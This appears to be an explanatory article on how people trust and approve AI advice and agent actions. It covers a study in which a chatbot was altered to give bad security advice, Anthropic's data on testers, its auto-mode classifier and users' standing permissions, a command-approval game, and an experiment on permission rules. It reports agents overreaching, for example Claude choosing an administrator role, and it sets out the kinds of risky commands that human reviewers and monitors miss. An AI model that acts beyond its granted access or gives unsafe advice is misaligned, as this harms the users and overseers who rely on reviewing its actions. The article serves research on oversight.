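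Three people followed none of the bad advice, and one of them, the nurse, seems to have avoided it by accident. She asked the chatbot to compare antivirus brands, so the advice to install several never came up. She then tried to apply the firewall advice in the settings of her new antivirus program, where it didn't work.

The chatbot meant to give sound advice also led people to weaken their protection. When some participants pressed it for specific firewall rules, it gave example ports, and they created rules the researchers considered risky. It also suggested long screen lock delays for convenience. One man extended his from 5 minutes to 30 on its recommendation, although he thought it "a bit of a risk". These were ordinary chatbot errors that nobody had planted. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024, and current models probably make fewer such errors.

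### Following advice without trusting it

Participants noticed that something was wrong with bad advice more often than they rejected it. Lit and colleagues classified them as trusting the chatbot in 34 of 42 cases when the advice was sound, but in only 11 of 28 when it was bad. (They did not classify the remaining five tasks.) Yet participants followed more than half of the bad advice, and four did so after giving it very low trust ratings.

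One doubter, a student who disliked AI, gave the firewall advice the lowest possible rating but opened ports 20 and 21 anyway. Another student asked the chatbot to justify its password advice and got no good reason, but still made a password from a person's name and a pet's name.

The cashier's two decisions suggest why this happens. She rejected the antivirus advice because it conflicted with what people had always told her. She also had "little confidence" in the firewall advice, but she followed it because she had never configured a firewall and didn't know what else to do. People may follow advice they distrust when they have to finish a task and don't know another way to do it.

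The paper may undercount participants who were distrustful but followed the advice anyway. When a participant gave a middling rating of 3, the researchers classified it as trust or distrust partly by what the participant had done. Someone who had doubts but followed the advice could therefore be counted as trusting.

Researchers have also found a gap between trust and behaviour in larger experiments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions, and the students learned after each one that it had been wrong. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61% of the time they still changed their answer to the fifth question after discussing it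 with the assistant. They had felt unsure about that question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% across all groups would have switched by chance. The assistant's influence was therefore smaller than the 61% figure suggests, but it still swayed some students despite its bad record.

*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 40 people visited an absent friend's home and met the friend's robot. Those whose robot malfunctioned rated it less trustworthy, but they were just as willing to carry out its odd requests, which included logging in to the friend's laptop with a password it supplied. Afterwards, 65% explained that they were simply following instructions.

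In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a robot asked passers-by to let it through the secured door of a student dormitory. Of the 15 individuals and groups who mentioned that the robot could be a bomb threat, 13 let it through. Some of them may have thought of a bomb only when the interviewer asked about their concerns, so this is weaker evidence that people act against a suspicion they already hold.

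People may also rely on a source they trust less because they are uncomfortable asking one they trust more. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. An employee who doubts a chatbot's firewall advice might hesitate to call the IT department for the same reason.

### Why correct directions made wrong advice more believable

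The chatbot's answers included both advice on what to do, such as turning off the screen lock, and directions for doing it, such as the list of menus to click through. The altered chatbot usually gave accurate directions even when its advice was bad, and several participants judged the advice by the directions.

The clearest case is a man who received the bad encryption advice and then the bad screen lock advice. He refused to disable the lock, yet his trust rating rose from 2 to 3. Based on his chat log, Lit and colleagues attribute the increase solely to the chatbot's accurate directions to the settings panel. Another man had tested the chatbot by asking which device he was probably using. It answered Windows 10, and its Windows 10 directions matched his screen. He gave it the highest rating on both tasks with bad advice, disabled the screen lock and followed the password advice.

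Directions that were wrong, or only seemed wrong, reduced trust in the chatbot. The nurse lost all trust in it when its firewall directions did not match her antivirus program, though the directions were correct for Windows and it was the advice itself that was bad. In a pilot with three people, faulty directions damaged trust so badly that the researchers corrected them in both versions of the chatbot before the main study.

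Judging a chatbot this way is understandable. A person can check a direction within seconds by seeing whether the button is there. Nothing on the screen shows whether port 21 ought to be open, and the computer works normally after the change. The only feedback participants received was about the directions, and it was nearly always good.

Jones and colleagues found that this kind of immediate feedback determines whether people learn to distrust an assistant. When students learned the correct answer after each question, an assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded 61% of them on the fifth, compared with 95% for one that had been right four times. Without feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%, so the earlier wrong answers made almost no difference. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) also observed that some users checked the first few things an AI agent did and trusted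 everything after that. A user who checks only the directions could similarly come to trust the advice.

Still, the Waterloo and Guelph researchers did not vary the accuracy of the directions in the main study, so their evidence for this effect is a few ratings and comments. A proper test would give two groups the same bad advice, with correct directions for one group and faulty directions for the other. If the effect is real, better chatbots will make it stronger, since their directions will almost always work.

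### Familiar topics and plausible reasons

Participants resisted the screen lock advice most and the firewall advice least. Lit and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. Most people can see why an unlocked laptop full of customer data is a risk, even if they don't know how the lock works, but far fewer know what a port does. All three of the software workers who received the bad firewall advice appear to have followed it, so general technical experience did not make up for a lack of knowledge about firewalls.

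Jones and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their assistant persuaded people 84% of the time on questions where they had felt unsure. It persuaded them less often, though still 42% of the time, when it argued against a correct answer they had been very confident about.

Passwords don't fit the pattern, because four of the five participants followed the bad advice even though nearly everyone has been told to avoid short passwords. Lit and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's reason, that long passwords are outdated, helped persuade them. People have seen password rules change and differ between websites, so one more change may not have surprised them.

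The antivirus advice also came with a plausible reason, that a second program might catch what the first missed. One participant called this "a smart move". The two people who knowingly rejected the advice already knew that antivirus programs should not run together. The reason seems to have persuaded people who didn't know a specific fact that contradicted it.

In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, an assistant that could argue for a wrong answer in conversation succeeded 42% of the time, while a one-line message stating the same kind of answer succeeded 17% of the time. Assignment was random, so this is good evidence that the conversation made the difference. But people in the Waterloo and Guelph study followed advice even when they rejected the reasons for it. For example, a graduate student doubted the chatbot's claim that most computers aren't designed to hold sensitive information,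 but still left the disk unencrypted.

Besides familiarity, the tasks differed in whether participants had a decision to make. They had to decide whether to encrypt and how long to wait before locking the screen, whereas for the firewall task they just had to configure the firewall. The same graduate student said that having a decision to make helped him evaluate the chatbot, while the earlier tasks seemed to have only one way to do them. If he is right, an organisation could get employees to think harder about access by asking them "which ports does this program need?" instead of telling them to "set up the firewall", regardless of how much they know about ports.

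Knowledge of a field does not always help people notice a problem. Li and colleagues tampered with AI agents, had 303 people work with them, and asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. With only a general warning at the start, 6.8% of technical specialists noticed something, compared with 9.6% of other users. The difference is too small to show that expertise did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. In the Waterloo and Guelph study, the people who resisted knew a fact that contradicted the advice. A specialist may have no such fact when the fault lies in how an agent reached its answer. The results are also not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they refused to act on it.

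### Weaknesses in the design

The study had only 15 participants, so its percentages are imprecise. Twelve participants (80%) followed at least one piece of bad advice, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 93%. The differences between tasks are even less certain. If the topic made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between the firewall and screen lock results would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That would be fairly convincing if the researchers had predicted this gap, but it is the widest of ten possible comparisons, and the chance that at least one of the ten would be this wide is higher than 3%.

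The study had no control group that did the tasks without a chatbot, so some of the people who left the disk unencrypted might have done so without any advice. This is less of a problem for the firewall result, because hardly anyone would think of opening ports 20 and 21 unprompted. The password task has a partial comparison, because all ten people who received good advice followed it. This suggests that the weak passwords came from the bad advice and not from habit. Everyone also received the bad advice last, after three tasks in which the chatbot had mostly been helpful, so participants may have followed it because they had come to trust the chatbot or because they were tired.

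Participants also could not look anything up, whereas someone at home could search for "should I open port 21" and quickly find warnings. The University of Waterloo's *You're better at spotting malware than you think* reports on another experiment led by Brandon Lit, in which about 36 people received messages from fake colleagues asking them to install programs. They could research each program and refuse to install it. They identified malware with 75% accuracy overall, and novices with 68%. The results aren't directly comparable because judging a program is a different task from judging advice, but people who could search online and refuse did reasonably well.

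The experiment's most serious weakness is that all five task descriptions told participants to consult the chatbot and to base what they did on its advice. The firewall task, for example, required a firewall that was "setup, configured, and running based on the advice of the security AI chatbot". A junior software developer explained his middling trust rating by writing, "I trust it because I was told to use it". Some of the compliance was therefore obedience to the researchers. In Salem and colleagues' study, 20% of participants mentioned the experiment when they explained their actions, though nobody had told them to obey the robot. The Waterloo and Guelph participants had some freedom, since the introduction said they could decide when a task was complete.

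Lit and colleagues reply that an employee whose company provides a chatbot for setting up a laptop is under much the same pressure. That is a fair defence for this situation, but it doesn't apply to someone who chooses to ask a public chatbot about a home router, and even a new employee can usually call somebody. The cashier wrote that she would have encrypted her disk only if her employer directly told her to, an option the experiment didn't offer. Participants would also have had something to lose if the laptop had been real.

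Other features of the study probably made people more careful than usual. The researchers asked about trustworthiness after every task, which few workplaces do, and a three-letter password is much easier to recognise as bad advice than most real mistakes. It is therefore unclear whether compliance in ordinary use would be higher or lower than the study's 53%. There is little evidence from everyday life. For AlgorithmWatch's *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, a journalist asked computer repair shops in Germany about clients who had followed incorrect chatbot instructions. Shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt had seen none, but one in Munich was familiar with the problem.

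### Two untested proposals

Lit and colleagues suggest that chatbots display advice separately from directions, in a different colour or in its own box. "Open ports 20 and 21" would appear apart from the list of menus to click through, and users might then notice that correct directions don't mean the ports should be open. This would help people who knew enough to object but were reassured by the directions. It would do little for the cashier, who already doubted the firewall advice but had nothing to compare it with.

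Lit and colleagues also propose that company chatbots link to sources by default, preferably to security policies on an internal server that the company controls. Such a link would have given the cashier her employer's actual rule. They acknowledge that if the links go to public websites, an attacker could redirect them to fraudulent pages, but they hope that anti-phishing training has prepared employees for that. The policies also have to be current, as Amazon's outdated wiki showed.

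A link helps only if people open it, and those who most need to may be the least likely to do so. A participant in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The man who disabled his screen lock trusted the chatbot completely, so he would have had little reason to click. A company could show the relevant sentence of its policy, such as the one setting the maximum screen lock delay, beside the chatbot's advice so that users don't have to be suspicious to see it.

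## Approval prompts in Claude Code and in a browser game

Participants in the Waterloo and Guelph experiment had to change the settings themselves, whereas the user of a coding agent only has to answer a permission prompt. Two sets of results from August 2026 show how well people screen these prompts when some requests are harmful. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, while players of a browser game approved about a third. Neither group was changing access on a real system, but Anthropic also published data on the permissions its users give Claude Code in their own work.

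### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

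Anthropic reports that the testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. It compared them with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the disagreements: the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

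| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that if the testers had acted as a second check and reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have caught 6 more commands, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Amazon's paired reviewers would have the same weakness if they relied on the same wiki. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepts Anthropic's argument that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

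### How much of the failure was fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the researchers chose at random when each person would see it. People who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, and if the late group contained more of them, its rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had declined.

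Fatigue within the session also explains few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have got through.

Most testers were ready to approve a dangerous command almost from the start. They may have brought the habit from earlier work with agents or other software. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have seen no reason to protect a computer that wasn't theirs. Each problem would need a different remedy, and a shorter session would solve none of them. The study recorded only the testers' decisions, so it cannot show which explanations are correct.

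### The missing count of safe commands

Anthropic's August report gives no figure for how many safe commands either the testers or the classifier blocked. Readers need that figure to judge a catch rate, because a reviewer who refuses everything also catches every dangerous command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) shows how much this can matter. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tried both on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached:

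| | Overreaching actions blocked | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 83% | 0.4% |

The first stage alone has a catch rate ten percentage points higher than the full system. But it would wrongly stop about one ordinary action in twelve, and developers would soon turn it off. Anthropic accepted the lower catch rate to avoid that.

The March figures make it unlikely that the classifier reached 89% in August by blocking nearly everything, although Anthropic had changed it in the meantime. The best available comparison for the testers is everyday use, where people refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused ordinary prompts at that rate, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but they needed a very strong reason to refuse anything.

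The 52 overreaching actions were also a more realistic test of the classifier than the planted commands, because they came from real sessions in which Claude went too far while trying to do what the user had asked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A planted command probably has less connection to the user's request, so the classifier has less reason to make this mistake. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, so the sample is too small to show whether real overreach is harder to catch than planted commands.

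### Testers with nothing to lose

Anthropic published the August study to justify making auto mode the default, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also built the classifier and reported the test without listing the dangerous commands. If those commands resembled the ones it had used to improve the classifier, the 89% figure would overstate the classifier's performance.

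That problem does not affect the testers' 13.6%, and with so many testers, chance could move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a greater concern, because the testers had no customers, passwords or unfinished work of their own on the machine. A tester who approved the command thinking "this is only a test computer" was right, since nothing happened. A developer connected to a live database has more reason to read the command before approving it.

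The testers' background is also unclear. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. Professional testers may know less about shell commands than developers do. But the participants knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

The result is good evidence that people approve most dangerous commands when working on somebody else's disposable system, but weaker evidence of how an administrator would act when changing who can read a company's customer data. Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

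### Permissions that users give to Claude Code

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in the March report. Refusals therefore fell by more than half in five months. An approval rate is weak evidence of how many harmful requests get through. Refusals may have fallen because users paid less attention, newer models proposed fewer objectionable actions, or the most cautious users changed how they work.

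The data on users' settings are more informative because they record real changes in access. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that let Claude Code run some shell commands without asking. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Only 1–2% of users had rules that were all narrower than that. The share with a hand-made rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

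A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

These users gave a program lasting permission to do almost anything on their machines. Their choices are closer to a real access change than the testers' clicks were, but less like a response to AI advice, because users wrote many of the rules themselves and the agent does not argue for the "don't ask again" option in Claude Code's prompt. The figures also don't show that the users were careless. A developer who runs Claude Code on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it may reasonably allow everything, and Anthropic does not report how many users had such a setup.

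The rules also complicate the comparison between prompts and automatic review. The testers' 13.6% measures how well people answer the prompts they see, so people whose rules suppress most prompts could be even less protected.

### The rejection of plans

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it edits code, thirteen times the rate at which they reject permission prompts. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than individual commands.

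Part of the gap comes from what counts as a rejection. Anthropic's user guide *Choose a permission mode* lists the option for declining a plan as "No, keep planning", after which the user tells Claude what to change. A user who likes a plan but wants one more feature will choose that option. Refusing a shell command more often means the user doesn't want it to run. The 39% therefore includes ordinary requests for revision as well as objections, and nobody has published how many there are of each.

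People may still read plans more carefully than commands, for several reasons that no experiment has tested. A plan describes a result in ordinary language, and the user usually has an opinion about it. A command is a step towards that result, often in notation the user can't easily read. Plans also arrive less often than prompts, which can number dozens or hundreds a day. Declining a plan tends to improve the work, while refusing a command delays it. The graduate student in the Waterloo and Guelph study similarly said that having a decision to make helped him evaluate the chatbot.

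If this is right, an agent could put access changes in the plan, where people are more likely to question them. But the plan would have to be specific. In the billing case at Anthropic, a plan that listed "read-only access to billing" would have matched the user's request, and the mistake was the administrator role that Claude chose later. A user could have caught the mistake from the plan only if it had named the role.

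Frequent rejection does not prove independent judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts work with a coding agent that favoured one of two defensible options at random. The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of their analytical decisions.

Approving a plan can also determine who reviews the commands that follow. The first option on the list normally approves the plan and starts auto mode, while a separate option lets the user review each edit. A user focused on the plan may give that choice little attention.

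### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. It had a model score each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

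At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the experiment with paid testers, this comparison involves real projects and harm that people presumably did not want.

However, users chose their own modes. Developers who work on important systems may prefer to approve commands themselves, as Anthropic advises, and their mistakes do more damage whichever mode they use. Manual sessions could then contain more serious harm even if manual review worked better. Comparing similar tasks on similar systems would reduce this problem, but Anthropic does not report doing so.

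Counting only flagged sessions can distort the comparison further. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 6 in each group contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares are 6/95 = 6.3% and 6/250 = 2.4%. These percentages match Anthropic's, even though the two modes are equally safe in this example. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and set off more false alarms. There is no evidence that it happened, but ruling it out would require the number of sessions in each mode and the share that the system flagged.

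The evidence that the classifier catches more than people do therefore comes mainly from the experiment. The flagged sessions are consistent with that conclusion but add little support for it.

### A game about approving commands

People did far better in a browser game in which they reviewed a coding agent's commands. Players approved or denied each command against the clock, and the game had warned them that some were threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of his game, with about 409,000 decisions. Roughly 34% of the commands were threats.

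The average player missed about a third of the threats. Without the 7% of players who approved every prompt, the miss rate would have been about 29%. An average play had only about ten commands and three or four threats.

The miss rate depended on the kind of threat:

| Kind of threat | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Openly destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Changes that persist after the session | 23.8% |
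| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reaching for credentials or files outside the task | 35.0% |

The last row is the most relevant to access. An agent that reads a file of cloud credentials can use whatever permissions those credentials carry, even though no setting has changed. Players missed such commands three times as often as openly destructive ones. This fits the argument that too much access is easy to accept because nothing visibly breaks. A command to read a file looks like ordinary work, unlike a command to delete every file. But access changes can look alarming too, and Wauters's examples of openly destructive commands include one that gives every user of a computer full permission over every file on it.

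For some commands, the right answer depended on facts the player did not have. The most divisive command displayed the file that configures a user's command line, and 45.9% of players approved it. Some developers keep secret keys in that file, so the same request would leak them on some computers and be harmless on others. A real user might know what the file contained, but a colleague or an outside reviewer probably would not.

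Players also blocked many safe commands. They refused 59% of requests to use a company's internal source of software packages and 45% of requests to delete old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. The others who caught every threat did so partly by refusing many commands. At work, refusals like these would hold up the agent several times an hour, and Wauters expects people would respond by becoming less cautious.

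Players of the game lost points for approving threats and for blocking safe commands, and the game froze for a couple of seconds after either mistake. A third of plays ended with a negative score. In everyday work, people are rarely penalised so quickly for a wrong approval.

Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a play. The later worsening resembles the decline among Anthropic's testers, but a play lasted only about ten commands, which left little time for a habit to form. Wauters suggests that players may have rushed as time ran out.

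### The low-prevalence effect

Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, and Wauters's players missed about 34%. One likely reason is that the players saw dangerous commands more often. Every third command in the game was a threat, while a tester who answered 50 prompts saw only one.

Psychologists have studied this difference in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of the targets when prevalence, the share of images that contain a target, is low. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the first experiment on this effect, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut prevalence from 50% to 1% and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Detection fell further in a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely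 to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to distinguish these explanations. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "nothing there", but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change.

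A change in the evidence people demand can have a very large effect by itself. Suppose a reviewer gives each command a suspicion score. Safe commands score 0 on average and harmful ones 1.2, and both vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses any command above a chosen threshold:

| Threshold | Harmful commands caught | Safe commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 66% | 21% |
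| 2.30 | 14% | 1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but catches about as many threats as Wauters's players did in the first and about as many as Anthropic's testers did in the second. The averages of 0 and 1.2 are invented, so the example shows only that a higher threshold could explain the whole gap. The example also matches the players' readiness to refuse safe commands and the rarity of refusals in everyday use.

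The higher threshold may even make sense for a reviewer who cares only about the number of mistakes. With 10 harmful commands in 1,000, the lower threshold would produce about 208 wrong refusals and 3 misses, and the higher one about 11 wrong refusals and 9 misses. For access changes, one miss can do far more harm than 200 short delays, but the reviewer notices the delays rather than the misses.

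Low prevalence may not be the whole explanation. In the original experiment, the miss rate rose to 30%, far short of 86%. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with dramatic results were more likely to be published, which would make the effect look larger than it is. Searching an image for a shape also differs from working out what a command does.

The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after each answer whether they had been right, since this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. In some experiments without feedback, people sorting items into categories did the opposite and began to count more borderline items as targets when real ones became rare. A permission prompt gives very little feedback, so Caruso and colleagues' results suggest a weaker effect for prompts than for laboratory searches with constant feedback.

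The email experiment in *Hacking The Human* comes closer to security decisions. Participants handled 300 email interactions, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1%. An email can be as plausible as a command, so this result makes it more likely that how common attacks are also affects how people respond to permission prompts.

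Wauters's players and Anthropic's testers differed in many other ways. The game warned its players about threats and gave them nothing to do except review commands, while the testers had coding work to finish. Many players probably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, because they found the subject interesting. The two groups also saw different commands. To isolate the effect of prevalence, researchers would have to give similar people the same commands in the same setting and change only the proportion that were harmful.

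### Planting test commands

If people miss harmful requests because they rarely see any, a company could show them more by planting harmless imitations. Airports already do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. One image in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 images, many or all containing a T, and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with no rise in false alarms.

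Planting targets mostly helped people find similar targets. When people searched for both Ts and Os, planting mainly Ts helped them find Ts. The same might well be true of prompts, so planted deletion commands might do little to help a developer notice an administrator role that is broader than the task needs. If so, a company worried about access would have to plant over-broad grants.

Other remedies have worked poorly against the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues list studies in which forcing people to wait before answering, or filming them as they searched, did not remove the effect. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results, which is another reason for caution about Amazon's two-person reviews. These studies tested visual search, and permission prompts raise further problems, such as whether the person understands the command.

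### Automatic review as the default

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Newer versions start in auto mode on every plan unless an administrator or user has chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

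The change makes some kinds of access harder to grant than they were with a prompt. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from granting cloud roles or code repository permissions, and from exposing a program on the user's computer to the public internet. A user can often lift such a block, but only by naming both the action and what specifically makes it dangerous. Typing "give this account the administrator role" takes more thought than pressing a key, and the user must at least know which role is involved.

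Auto mode also suspends the broad standing rules that many users had created, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Because the classifier has already blocked several actions in that session, harmful actions are probably more common in these prompts than in ordinary ones. If people miss harmful actions partly because they are rare, they will probably review these prompts somewhat better.

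For extra safety, a company might instead have a person check every request the classifier allows, but harmful requests would be even rarer among those the person sees. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the classifier stops 89% of those and 0.4% of the safe ones. The person would see 11 harmful requests among about 9,870, or roughly one in 900. *Hacking The Human* describes this as a "prevalence paradox", in which the person becomes more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. The 6 extra commands that Anthropic's testers caught may therefore overstate what such a reviewer would add, because the testers had not spent months looking at requests that were almost always safe.

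Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and its current guide gives similar advice about sensitive operations. A user who follows that advice can switch back to manual prompts before changing who may read a production database. When Claude then asks to run a shell command, the prompt usually includes an option that both approves the command and returns the session to auto mode.

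## Deciding in advance: an experiment with allow, ask and never rules

Users who dislike both constant prompts and an automatic reviewer can set standing rules before an agent starts work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About half of those who answered the questions on permissions said they limited their agents in advance, for example through configuration files.

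Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules with 113 people from outside the software industry. Those who set rules stopped less overreach than those who had none. Rules made in advance ought to protect people better than prompts do, because the person decides with no half-finished task waiting and a "never" rule still applies when they are tired or in a hurry. But most of the participants' rules told the agent to ask, and when it did, they usually said yes.

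### Eighteen actions on a simulated day

Yan recruited US adults through an online testing service and paid them $10 for about eleven minutes. They supervised a scripted assistant as it sorted an inbox in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and wrapped up the travel plans in the evening. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Everyone saw the same plain-language descriptions, but participants worked under three different arrangements:

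- The full-review group (34 people) allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- The filtered group (44 people) decided on ten. Before the study, a language model had judged each action against the user's task and cleared eight to run automatically. It passed on all seven cases of overreach.
- The rules group (35 people) first set four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The choices were "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never". Five actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

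Two of the seven overreaching actions, reading bank transactions and reading private messages, come close to an access change. A user who allows either one gives the assistant information the task didn't require, much like a developer who lets a coding agent open a file of credentials. The other five were purchases, messages and a deletion. The rule on private information is also itself a permission, because it determines what the assistant may read for the rest of the session.

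### How much overreach each group stopped

| Group | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Filtered | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

After adjustment for the action and the order of presentation, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the full-review group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 percentage points less than the filtered group (3.2 to 25.8). On average, each person in the rules group let through about 1.4 more overreaching actions than someone in the full-review group and about 1.0 more than someone in the filtered group.

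Yan also applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes more comparisons. After correction, there was good evidence that the rules group did worse than people who reviewed everything (corrected p = 0.0089), but only suggestive evidence that it did worse than the filtered group, a difference that was no longer significant (corrected p = 0.0679). Yan chose this six-test correction after the fact, though it was stricter than the planned one. The data did not support either of the preregistered predictions, which were that rules would save time over full review and that they would match people's earlier preferences better than filtering did.

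Yan's full-review group allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and refused 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Participants could clearly tell the two apart, but they still approved four in ten of the overreaching actions.

### What happened after people chose "ask"

With 35 people and seven cases of overreach each, the rules group had 245 chances to stop one. The outcomes depended on the rule:

| Rule | Overreaching actions covered | Blocked | Carried out |
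|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 66 | 133 |
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 245 | 97 | 148 |

Of the 148 overreaching actions carried out, 133 went ahead because a participant looked at a prompt and approved it, and 33 of the 35 participants did so at least once. "Allow" rules accounted for only the other 15. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for just 10. They were far less willing to choose "allow" than the many Claude Code users who let their agent run shell commands without asking.

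When the assistant asked for approval, the rules group approved 66.8% of overreach, compared with 40.3% in the full-review group. If the rules group had approved each action at the same rate as the full-review group, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the full-review group, which had no rules.

This comparison is not randomised, because participants in the rules group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". The strictest people may be missing from the count because they chose "never". But that cannot explain the whole gap. Even if the rules group had seen prompts for all 46 of the actions that "allow" and "never" settled, and had refused every one, their approval rate would still have been 133 out of 245, or 54%.

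We don't know why they approved so much more. Setting rules may have left people feeling that they had already dealt with the risk, or the group may have happened to include people who were more lenient. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by having people set rules and then showing them every prompt anyway.

### Calling the airport and reading private messages

Approval varied a great deal between actions:

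| Overreaching action | Full review | Filtered | Rules (when asked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
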